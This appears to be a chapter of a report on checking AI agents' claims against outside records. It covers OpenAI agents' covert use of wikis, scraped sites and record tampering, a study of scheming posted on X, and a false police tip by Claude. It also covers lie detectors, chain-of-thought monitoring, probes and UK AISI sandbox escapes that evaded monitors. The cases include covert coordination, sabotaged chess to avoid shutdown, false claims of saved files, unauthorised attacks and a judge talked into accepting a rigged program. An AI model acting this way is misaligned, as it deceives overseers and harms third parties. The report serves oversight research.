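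**Network addresses.** eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that 98.5% of the suspected agent edits on DSEwiki came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. Many other companies use Azure too. If nearly all of OpenAI's agents and a fifth of other companies' agents used Azure, an edit by an OpenAI agent would be about five times as likely to come from Azure as an edit by another company's agent. Thousands of edits from Azure would hardly raise that ratio, because an operator may use one cloud service for all its agents. An address also identifies only the last machine to pass on the traffic, and the agents sometimes used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

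Visits from OpenAI's own addresses are harder to attribute to a hoax. A hoaxer could have invented the names, copied the phrases and rented computers from Azure, but could not easily have made OpenAI's staff visit the wiki. On 26 June, 33 addresses related to OpenAI visited it. That day accounted for 30% of the activity the researchers attribute to people at the company.

The logs also contain visits from ChatGPT-User, the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT. Any customer can trigger such a visit by asking ChatGPT to open a page, so it is not evidence that an OpenAI employee was looking. Visits by employees would show that people at OpenAI had seen the wiki, but not that OpenAI ran the agents. A company might investigate posts that used its name even if the agents belonged to someone else.

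### What OpenAI acknowledged

When the report came out, OpenAI told Seetharaman and Satter that it could not respond to findings it had not been able to review. Reuters and the researchers had declined to give it a copy in advance. The company still said that the activity was unrelated to its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The next day, OpenAI acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". According to NDTV, it admitted that its agents had written to "several internet sites" and said that clear standards for disclosing such incidents were overdue. This confirmed the researchers' main conclusion, that OpenAI ran the agents. But the company did not say what it had known or when it had learned of the incident (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

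The wiki could not settle those questions. The June visits suggest that somebody at OpenAI had found the posts by then. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which could mean June or August. Other sources said that attempts to widen the company's investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged the investigation. Outsiders don't have the internal messages that might show who was right.

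The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. The report's date would at least show by when OpenAI knew about the incident.

The researchers also couldn't see the agents' private reasoning, so they had limited evidence of why the agents cooperated. They don't know whether the tasks were part of training or testing. They can't tell how many agents took part, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share a name.

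Access to a company's internal records can answer such questions, but only for the events that access covers. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked inside OpenAI for a total of six days to study the attack on Hugging Face. They focused on 7 to 13 July, after the wiki edits had stopped. The final reports on the attack, which OpenAI and METR published on 26 August, did not explicitly mention the wiki.

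### Volunteers widen the search

The wiki posts contained odd names and phrases that other people could search for. Within hours of the report's publication, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same wording elsewhere. He belongs to the volunteer group Swarmchasers, which soon found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Most of the finds were small. The volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company, and many of the finds had no independent confirmation.

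Other investigators counted different numbers of sites. In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed findings from six individuals or groups. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Everyone the reporters spoke to agreed that there were more than ten, although Reuters could not check each claim. The investigators looked for identical strings of text, similar usernames and the same unusual questions, such as one about cancer in Iowa.

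A match of this kind is strongest if an outside record dates it to before 4 September. After that, anyone, including another AI agent, could have copied the names and phrases from the published data. As with geolocation, the details that count are ones the investigator didn't search for. For example, if the investigator searched for a username, a page that also showed an agent working on the same question within the same few minutes would be good evidence.

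Records that people kept for other reasons helped reveal undisclosed agent activity. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes a chemistry teacher's wiki with nearly 30 agent edits from May to July. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University had recorded agents requesting one campus news address tens of thousands of times. Their requests included queries about FBI crime data and a user's access key. Investigators therefore need to remove secrets and personal details before publishing their findings.

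The overlap between two searches can give a rough estimate of how much both have missed:

estimated total = sites in list A × sites in list B / sites in both lists

Suppose two investigators found 18 and 23 sites, and 12 sites were on both lists. The estimated total would be 18 × 23 / 12, or about 35. Together they would have found 29 sites, leaving about six undiscovered. But the formula assumes that the searches are independent and that every site is equally easy to find. Investigators who start from the same wiki posts will tend to find the same sites, which makes the estimate too low. No investigator would find agents that used ordinary names and wrote nothing in public.

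### Findings since September

*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes six further incident reports that OpenAI published in mid-September, the first under a new disclosure framework. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. It said it had found no sign that the agents had accessed accounts or non-public information there.

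Outside searches continued to add to the company's account. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce had found details of this activity on the open web and alerted OpenAI. Transluce also reported that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. The department reviewed its systems and found no evidence of impact. Transluce described some of the other activity it found as "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". This category is useful when the evidence shows that an agent was active but not who operated it.

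On 1 October, the digital forensics company Asymmetric Security published evidence that OpenAI agents had taken data, most of it public, from 55 websites between March and 20 September. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigators also found signs that the software had tried to erase records. If some of those attempts succeeded, a search of the surviving traces will undercount the activity.

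The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had an advantage over the volunteers because it could examine its own systems. On 5 October it reported unapproved edits, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool and millions of automated requests. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, says it published a list of the edits. The foundation found no evidence that agents had used its sites to coordinate. Even with its own logs, it said only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents, as Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) points out. It also said only that the traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May.

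Wikimedia was also concerned about how much work the investigation had taken, and asked AI companies to make their agents easy for website owners to identify. That would make it much easier to attribute the activity of agents that follow the rules, but website owners would still have to search for agents that hide their identity.

### What users post about their own agents

Much agent activity never reaches a public website, but users sometimes post screenshots of it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, searched these posts for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They also counted related behaviour, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction. Their method is a form of open-source intelligence (OSINT), which draws conclusions from public material.

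The study collected 3,391,950 posts from X, dated between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, discarded the clearly irrelevant posts. This left 183,420, which the study calls transcripts.

Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each post based on its text and any images. A score of 5 out of 9 required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, and scheming had to be more plausible than innocent explanations. A post could still score 5 if the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or its credibility was in some doubt. In total, 895 posts scored 5 or more, which left 698 incidents after the team merged reports of the same event and removed experiments.

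The number of incidents rose much faster than the number of posts about the subject:

| | First month | Last month | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents scoring 5 or more | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Posts with AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |

Growing interest in scheming therefore doesn't easily explain the whole increase. But the comparison can't separate a change in the models' behaviour from a change in how people use them. Five times as many agents misbehaving at the same rate would produce about five times as many incidents. Users may also have moved from chatbots to coding agents, which can do more damage and leave more detailed evidence for users to capture. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that greater use of agents, or more reporting of good evidence, could account for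 some of the rise. To measure the rate of misbehaviour, they would need monthly counts of agent sessions, which the AI companies hold.

The total also depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left only 182. In a test on 52 posts, Opus 4.6's scores agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts' scores agreed with each other (0.77 compared with 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests that the model scores posts much as an expert would, but it doesn't show that the posts are genuine, because the experts judged the same screenshots.

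Anyone can edit a screenshot. The team told the scoring model to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible evidence, which should remove careless fakes but not careful ones. Links to shared chats are more reliable, because the AI company hosts the conversation and the user can't rewrite the replies. But they usually cover only chatbots, and many of the most serious incidents involved agents working on a user's computer. For those, an overseer could ask the user for the original log and compare it with the model provider's copy.

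Even a genuine screenshot may depend on what the model says about itself. In one incident, an agent recommended a system design that kept it in charge, then "admitted" to a bias towards control when the user confronted it, but it may have been agreeing with the accusation. In another, Claude Opus 4.6 twice confirmed that it had saved files when it had not, and the user lost the data. Checking the disk can show whether the files were saved, without a confession from the model.

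The only incident to score 8 also had the best outside evidence. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and published a blog post attacking the volunteer maintainer who rejected it. The submission and the blog post were public, so the attack can be confirmed without relying on anyone's screenshots. The maintainer also wrote his own account. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which did not ask for such behaviour, though that evidence comes from the owner and not from an outside source.

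The sample also leaves out deception that worked, because users can post only what they notice. Most who notice something never post it. People on X are not typical users, and a widely shared incident may prompt others to look for similar ones. So the 698 incidents are neither a full count of scheming nor a random sample of it.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method with the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. These reports can reveal a problem that trials missed, and a sudden rise in them can help investigators decide where to look. But they can't be used to work out how often a side effect occurs, because many patients never report one. Public posts about AI models have the same uses and limits, so an overseer who sees a cluster of posts about one model should next look for records that the users didn't write, such as a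 code-hosting site's history or a company's server logs.

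## Omissions, uncheckable claims and false records

A report can pass every check described so far and still mislead the overseer. The agent may have left out something important or made claims that no record can settle. Someone, possibly another AI agent, may also have put false information into the record.

### True statements that mislead

Suppose a company asks a purchasing agent to choose a haulier for 20,000 pallets a year. The agent has three quotes and each haulier's delivery log. It reports: "Norvale quoted the lowest price, £84 a pallet. It delivered 96% of its consignments on time last quarter, more than either competitor. We recommend Norvale." The quotes and logs support both factual sentences, so the report's precision is 100%. But the agent used only the first and third rows of this table:

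| | Norvale | Carrow | Dunmere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted price per pallet | £84 | £92 | £95 |
| Price with all surcharges | £99 | £92 | £95 |
| On time, last quarter | 96% | 94% | 93% |
| On time, last 12 months | 81% | 94% | 92% |

Norvale's quote leaves out £15 of surcharges that the other two include. Carrow would therefore cost £140,000 less a year, and it was much more punctual over the full year. A program that checks the report claim by claim would find nothing wrong.

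The agent may not have meant to mislead anyone, since it may have read only the first page of each quote. If its transcript shows that the agent opened the surcharge schedule and never mentioned it, the overseer should ask why.

A true claim can also mislead through its wording. "Norvale has had no safety warnings this year" is true but nearly useless if the agent writes it on 9 January, because it covers little more than a week.

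An overseer can prevent much of this by deciding what the report must cover before the agent sees any quotes. The list might require the full price per pallet and the share of deliveries on time over the past 12 months, for all three bidders. If the agent then enters £99 for Norvale, it undermines its own recommendation. If it enters £84, the figure won't match the quote, and if it enters nothing, the gap is obvious. The overseer should write the list, because an agent that has already read the logs can pick the quarter that best supports its recommendation.

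Medical researchers do something similar when they register a clinical trial's planned outcomes before it starts. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the outcomes the researchers had said they would report. In 58, the discrepancies were serious enough that the team wrote to the journal asking for a correction. Registration hadn't stopped selective reporting, but it let outsiders prove that it had happened. An overseer who sets a list of required items also has to compare the finished report with it.

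In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court distinguished half-truths, which are misleading because of what they leave out, from pure omissions, where the speaker says nothing on the subject. A required list helps with both, but only for subjects the overseer thought to include. If Norvale's emails mention that its drivers plan to strike, and the list doesn't cover strikes, the agent can leave this out. The overseer could give the same files to a second agent and ask it for the strongest case against Norvale. That may turn up the planned strike, though an agent built on a similar model may overlook the same things.

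### Claims that no record settles

"I chose Norvale because it was the cheapest" is a claim about the agent's reasons, and no outside record of those exists. The agent's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter because it is also a self-report. But the overseer can test what the claim implies, for example by taking a saved copy of the agent from before it made its choice, raising Norvale's quoted price to £110 and running the copy 20 times. If the copy still recommends Norvale in 19 runs, price probably wasn't the reason. If it switches to Carrow, price mattered, but the agent may have had other reasons as well.

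Anthropic used a test of this kind in 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the company had found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. When assessing these incidents, Anthropic edited parts of a transcript to give stronger evidence that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking, even though it recognised that real harm was more likely. This weakens the excuse that the model thought the exercise was a simulation, but it can't show what the model believed the first time.

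Some work is too new or too specialised to compare with any outside record. The overseer can sometimes solve this by asking for the result in a form that is easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. A proof that a computer can check is also easy to verify, provided a person confirms that the theorem in the file is the one the agent claims to have proved. A new laboratory measurement can't be checked this way, so the right verdict is "undecidable" until another laboratory repeats it.

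Records may also appear too late to inform a decision. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) gives the example of disaster charities. Donations usually peak just after the disaster, when there may be little reliable evidence online about who is collecting the money. The overseer can wait for the evidence or, if the decision is urgent, make a smaller first payment to limit the loss.

Vague wording is easier to fix. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled that in 1951 his office had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, so almost any outcome would have been consistent with the forecast.

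"Norvale has a strong delivery record" has the same fault. The overseer can ask the agent to replace it with a claim that can be checked against the delivery log, such as "Norvale delivered at least 90% of its consignments on time over the past 12 months". The log shows 81%, so that claim is false. If the agent won't give a number and a period, the overseer should ignore the original sentence when making the decision.

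Some claims will still be uncheckable, so the overseer should count them separately. If their share rises from 10% to 40% after checks begin, the agent may have shifted to claims that the records can't contradict, or it may just have moved to harder work.

### Sources written to mislead agents

An honest agent can repeat a lie that someone else wrote on a web page. If the checking program then finds the same page, it will mark the lie as supported.

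Much of the research on protecting agents from hostile web pages deals with hidden commands, such as an order to ignore the user and transfer money. Schlichtkrull points out that a page can do the same damage with false information alone. A site might falsely promise to refund 90% of an airline ticket's price three days after purchase, and a filter that looks for commands would find none. Some people have also posted fake listings on online marketplaces that warn human buyers away, hoping that bots will buy.

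To measure how often agents fall for this, Schlichtkrull wrote 60 scenarios with the help of Claude Opus 4, ten in each of six areas. In each one, a search had returned a misleading document, and a model had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The test then added a sentence that refuted the document, a critical background note on its source, or both. The figures show how often models passed the document on:

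| Model | No help | Refutation | Warning about the source | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of 19 models | 88.6% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 4.7% |

Fake charities fooled the models most often, 99.5% of the time without help, while misleading financial documents did so 71.4% of the time. Larger models did not reliably do better than smaller ones. A warning about the source helped much more than a refutation of the claim, except with the smallest Llama model, where it helped only slightly more. An overseer who has time for only one check on an unfamiliar page might therefore look at who runs it and what they stand to gain.

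The last column makes the defence look better than it would be in practice. Schlichtkrull wrote the refutations and warnings and gave them to the models, whereas a real agent would have to find them. According to the paper, the best automatic fact-checking systems of the time correctly verified only 60% to 65% of real-world claims. In addition, all 60 documents were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, and the test can't show how many good documents a more suspicious agent would reject. Newer models may do better or worse.

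Schlichtkrull proposes that agents, like human fact-checkers, corroborate what they read and assess its source before acting on it. Agents could start with databases of published fact-checks, because false claims often recur. But an attacker can plant false evidence where the checker will look, so corroboration helps most when it comes from a record that the interested party can't write. For example, customers' receiving logs are better evidence of Norvale's punctuality than any number of reviews.

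Estimates of how often propaganda appears in AI answers differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of their answers. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots with different questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually to say the information was disputed.

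Part of the gap comes from the questions, because NewsGuard built all of its prompts around stories the network had spread, and some imitated a user who wanted propaganda. Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots mainly cite the network's sites when reliable outlets have published little on a subject. If they are right, the risk is greatest for obscure claims, such as whether a small foreign supplier has broken sanctions, because the overseer has few other sources to check them against.

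AI-written pages also appear as sources. In a 2025 study of searches on subjects such as health and money, Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting AI text, classified about 10% of the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews as AI-written. Such detectors make mistakes, and AI-written pages can be accurate. But if similar models wrote both a claim and the page that confirms it, both may contain the same error, so the match is weak evidence.

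### Altered pictures of real places

Geolocation relies on details that would be hard to invent, such as a ridgeline or the position of a minaret. Someone who edits genuine footage doesn't have to invent them. They can add a fake vehicle to a scene where the place and the shadows are real.

The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions*, by staff of the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes a case that experts could not settle. On 15 June 2025, Iranian state media circulated what appeared to be security-camera footage of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street in Tajrish, a district of Tehran. Investigators located the buildings, compared the video with other footage and declared it genuine. But specialists in detecting AI images found blurred patches that suggested editing, and thought the explosion's effect on motorcycles and pedestrians looked unnatural.

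Other evidence documents the strike well, so nobody disputes that it happened. The case matters because investigators often treat "this happened here" and "this footage is genuine" as a single finding. They are separate claims, and whether the footage is genuine matters most when it is the only evidence of something new, such as who was in the building.

When the WITNESS staff wrote, Veo 3 and Sora 2 were recent video generators. Careful inspection could generally expose wholly invented scenes of real places, though the staff expected that to change. Small edits to real footage were already much harder to catch.

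AI models that check pictures can make the problem of false records worse. One team took a photograph of a shopping centre in Kut, Iraq, that had burned down in July 2025. They used an image generator to restore the building in the picture, then added a timestamp from that October. Gemini compared the shadows and street activity with the false timestamp and concluded that they matched. It mentioned the fire only when the team asked whether the building still looked like that. In another test, Gemini correctly placed a missile strike in Kyiv when the question was neutral, but gave the location as Los Angeles when the user suggested that city.

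An overseer should check whether an event happened separately from checking whether the picture of it was edited. If the picture shows a burned building, a satellite image from the same week can show what stood there on the claimed date. Footage that a different person took from another angle also helps, because a forger would have to make the same change in both. The original file is better than a copy from social media, where compression can hide signs of editing. For small changes indoors, there may be no second view or satellite image, and the overseer then has to leave the verdict as undecidable.

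### What a signed photograph can prove

An alternative to looking for signs of forgery is to have cameras record where their pictures came from. The best-known standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or program that follows the standard attaches a record to each file, which can show which device made the picture, when, and whether anyone edited it or an AI model generated it. The record also contains a hash of the picture, the same kind of fingerprint that protects a log, and the camera or program signs the whole record with a secret key.

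Anyone who receives the file can recalculate the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the picture has not changed since the device signed it, and whoever controls that key made those statements about it. If an outside timestamping service also signed the record, the picture existed by the time of that signature. Editing software can add a new signed entry for each change and keep the earlier ones, so the overseer can inspect the edit history.

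A camera's signed record doesn't show that the scene was what it seemed. The camera will also sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen, and the signature doesn't cover a caption that somebody adds later. A picture without a record isn't suspicious either, since most older cameras can't make one and many websites remove it on upload.

A signature is also only as reliable as the device that produces it. In 2025 a photographer showed that a Nikon Z6III would sign an image from another source. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates, so the signatures on honest users' photographs lost their value too.

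Suppose a driver sends the freight company a signed photograph of 40 pallets at the port. The overseer could ask for another with a random number, sent a minute earlier, written on a slip of paper beside the pallets. The number rules out an old photograph, and the signature makes later edits detectable. This is good evidence that somebody photographed 40 pallets just then. It doesn't show whose pallets they were or what was in them, so the port's log is still useful.

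### When an agent writes the record

Outside records help an overseer because someone other than the agent wrote them. But agents now fill in forms, update databases and edit web pages, and anyone who later checks those records may treat the agents' entries as evidence.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. During an automated test, it had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described the murder and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the killer, and Claude left the name and contact fields empty.

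Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case under the heading of sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted.

The evidence doesn't suggest a planned deception. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude appeared to be producing example content "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal", though the company said further analysis might change its view. The task fits that explanation, because it sent Claude to a random page and gave it nothing to gain from the murder inquiry. The police website's records can show what Claude submitted but not why, so no outside record can settle this claim about its intentions.

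The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. ABC News reports that the police have not explained why, so the site might not stop the next false tip. If this one had reached a detective, it would have looked like an anonymous tip that could have come from a real witness. The tip mentioned a description that wasn't on the page, but this would have been a weak clue at best that it was false, since a human witness could have read a description elsewhere.

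Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after Claude made it. The police say they heard about it nine days later, on 7 October, although Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found the entry in the website's tip records only after hearing about the submission.

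The police had the false record all along, but nothing in it identified the author. Only Anthropic could connect the tip to its model. This reverses the usual check, in which an outside record exposes an agent's false statement. The owners of a record often can't tell which entries came from agents, so they depend on the developer to look and tell them.

Developers can shorten the delay by logging every form an agent submits and reviewing that list within a day or so, instead of waiting for someone to read the full transcripts. They can also block the agent from submitting forms unless a person approves. The block has to be enforced outside the model, because an instruction may not be enough. Fortune mentions another case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

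Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It has also built tools that blocked every case in its report during testing. That was a fairly easy test, because the company already knew what those cases looked like. The measures don't cover other companies' agents, or Claude when a customer runs it.

Record keepers can partly protect themselves. A tip line can store anonymous entries separately from those where an officer has called the witness back. A company database can record which account made each change and keep the earlier version, since agents may also change existing entries. The case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog include an agent that alters records and one that mislabels a transcript.

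For the purchasing decision, the overseer would want to know whether any agent, including those working for Norvale, can write to the delivery logs. If one can, a backup from before it had access would show whether last year's figures have changed. The backup couldn't show whether this quarter's 96% was true when someone entered it. The overseer would need the customers' own receiving logs to check that.

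## How outside checks compare with judging the model itself

The mail gateway's log can show that three of the twelve supplier emails never went out. It can't show whether the freight agent knew this when it reported success, and an overseer can't use it to check claims about a phone call that nobody logged. The overseer can also look for signs of deception in the agent itself. The table compares checking an outside record with four ways of looking for those signs.

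| Method | What the overseer needs | When it can act | What it can reveal about intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have another AI model judge the text | The transcript and a model the overseer trusts | Before an action if the agent has to wait for the verdict, otherwise afterwards | Only what shows in the agent's words and actions |
| Read the written reasoning | The agent's full reasoning | Before an action, once the agent has written down a plan | Plans and motives, if the agent writes them down honestly |
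| Run a classifier on internal activations | Access to the running model, and labelled examples to train on | While the model is working | Whether the model treats its own statement as false |
| Ask the model to confess | A chance to question it | After the statement, but perhaps before anyone relies on it | Whatever the model knows and will admit |
| Check an outside record | A record that someone else wrote | Usually after the action | Very little on its own |

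### Judging the text and asking for confessions

Asking a model to confess is the easiest method. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. To collect lies, they first asked models neutral questions to learn what they believed, then asked again with a reason to answer falsely. One model, facing shutdown if it played chess too well, chose a bad move and kept to it when the user asked it to reconsider. The team collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 such settings.

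When asked about its own answers, Qwen3-235B separated lies from honest answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the kind of lie and the wording of the question, and smaller models did little better than chance. Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model playing a role stays in character when someone addresses it directly. An overseer could therefore show the transcript to a fresh copy of the model and ask about it in the third person.

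The team then trained Gemma models to recognise lies, using half the lie types and keeping the rest for testing. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. That was barely better than asking the untrained model, and larger untrained models often did better than the trained ones. More variety in the training data didn't help. A detector trained on one kind of false claim of inability also caught deliberately bad chess, but detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. This suggests they had learned the surface features of particular lies.

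Models may also be unable to confess to some false statements. In one setting, the team marked wrong answers with a star. Models picked the starred answer, then gave a reason that never mentioned the star. A model may be unable to detect that the star influenced it. The freight agent can reread its transcript to see how many emails it tried to send, but it may have no way to check why it preferred Norvale.

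The research group EleutherAI describes a larger comparison of lie detectors, a contest called Aletheia's Quest in which 19 teams competed in July 2026. The contest used models from three families, some of them trained to lie. In the text-only track, detectors could read the conversation, question the suspect model and consult a small trusted judge. In the other track, they could also read the suspect model's internal state.

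EleutherAI's text-only detector had the judge answer the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply. The judge then listed the reply's factual claims and decided whether the reply was honest. It decided twice, with the two options in opposite orders, to cancel out any preference for whichever came first. The table gives the average AUROC across the three model families on the contest's two validation datasets, Iris and Notus.

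| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' AI judge, text only | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Organisers' self-assessment by the suspect | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Organisers' best classifier on internal activations | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| EleutherAI, text only | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| EleutherAI, text and internal state | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Access to the model's internal state added little to EleutherAI's scores. A rival team, SAIN, overtook EleutherAI on the last day with about 0.95 and 0.97 on the two tracks. The self-assessments were no better than guesses, so not every model confesses as accurately as Qwen3-235B, whose confessions were nearly perfect.

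The text judges did well partly because models learn from much the same text, so a judge can guess what another model knows. EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which a suspect model responded to a trivia question by saying it didn't know the answer, though in half of them it did. The replies were identical, but three judges still scored between 0.66 and 0.76. Whether a judge could answer the question correctly itself was an even better predictor of whether the suspect knew the answer, at about 0.82. Guessing this way won't help much with the freight agent, because judges don't learn in training facts such as how many emails went through the gateway on Tuesday.

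A judge assessing a report of completed work has to rely on the transcript. In earlier tests, judges trusted confident closing messages and often missed altered logs. EleutherAI adds that an agent on a long job may deceive by omitting facts or slanting its report, without making any clearly false statement. Most of the lies in the contest were simpler than this.

### Reading the written reasoning

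Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor may find a plan to deceive before the agent carries it out. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reasoning can also reveal harmful goals that the model hasn't yet acted on. Outside records can't reveal such goals. Comparing a model's reasoning with its report can also expose a lie. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading in light of its own reasoning.

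The method works only as long as models write down what matters. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties the method depends on are weakening. In the technical report behind that warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026)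 also predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

A monitor that can't see an agent's reasoning has to rely on the agent's actions. In the weakest of UK AISI's simulated sandboxes, which limit what an agent can reach, 45% of the escape attempts by a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off such a monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The tested version had no safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

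Reading a model's reasoning is still useful in real incidents. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs, and that their reasoning remained transparent when they did. But honest-looking reasoning can be a poor guide to motive. In July 2026, during a UK AISI security test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

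### Reading the model's internal state

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to recognise patterns in these activations that accompany false statements. Methods that use a model's internals are called white-box, and those that use only its text are called black-box.

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the safety research group FAR.AI, argues that text-based monitoring has structural limits because the overseer needs a judge that is both trustworthy and capable enough, and one model may not be both. FAR.AI trained a model that judged transcripts accurately, except that it always declared them safe when a copy of itself had helped with biological weapons. Another of its models wrote a program that worked only for the one test case, then persuaded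 a weaker judge to accept it, even though the judge had been warned about that trick.

FAR.AI's other main objection is that a model's answers may contain no evidence of what it is hiding. FAR.AI trained a model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it discussed physics, and to deny this unless the user gave a password. Questioning the model didn't reveal this goal. Counting the word in its physics answers would have revealed it, so the example is stronger evidence against relying on interrogation than against checking behaviour. A simple probe doesn't depend on the model's answers, and has no goals that might lead it to collude with the model.

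Later results give this case some support. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts and tested them on agents that sometimes pursued a hidden task. In one set of environments, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best text monitor that saw actions but no reasoning. In another, the scores were 98.0% and 97.6%. The probes scored only slightly higher, but the text monitors cost orders of magnitude more to run.

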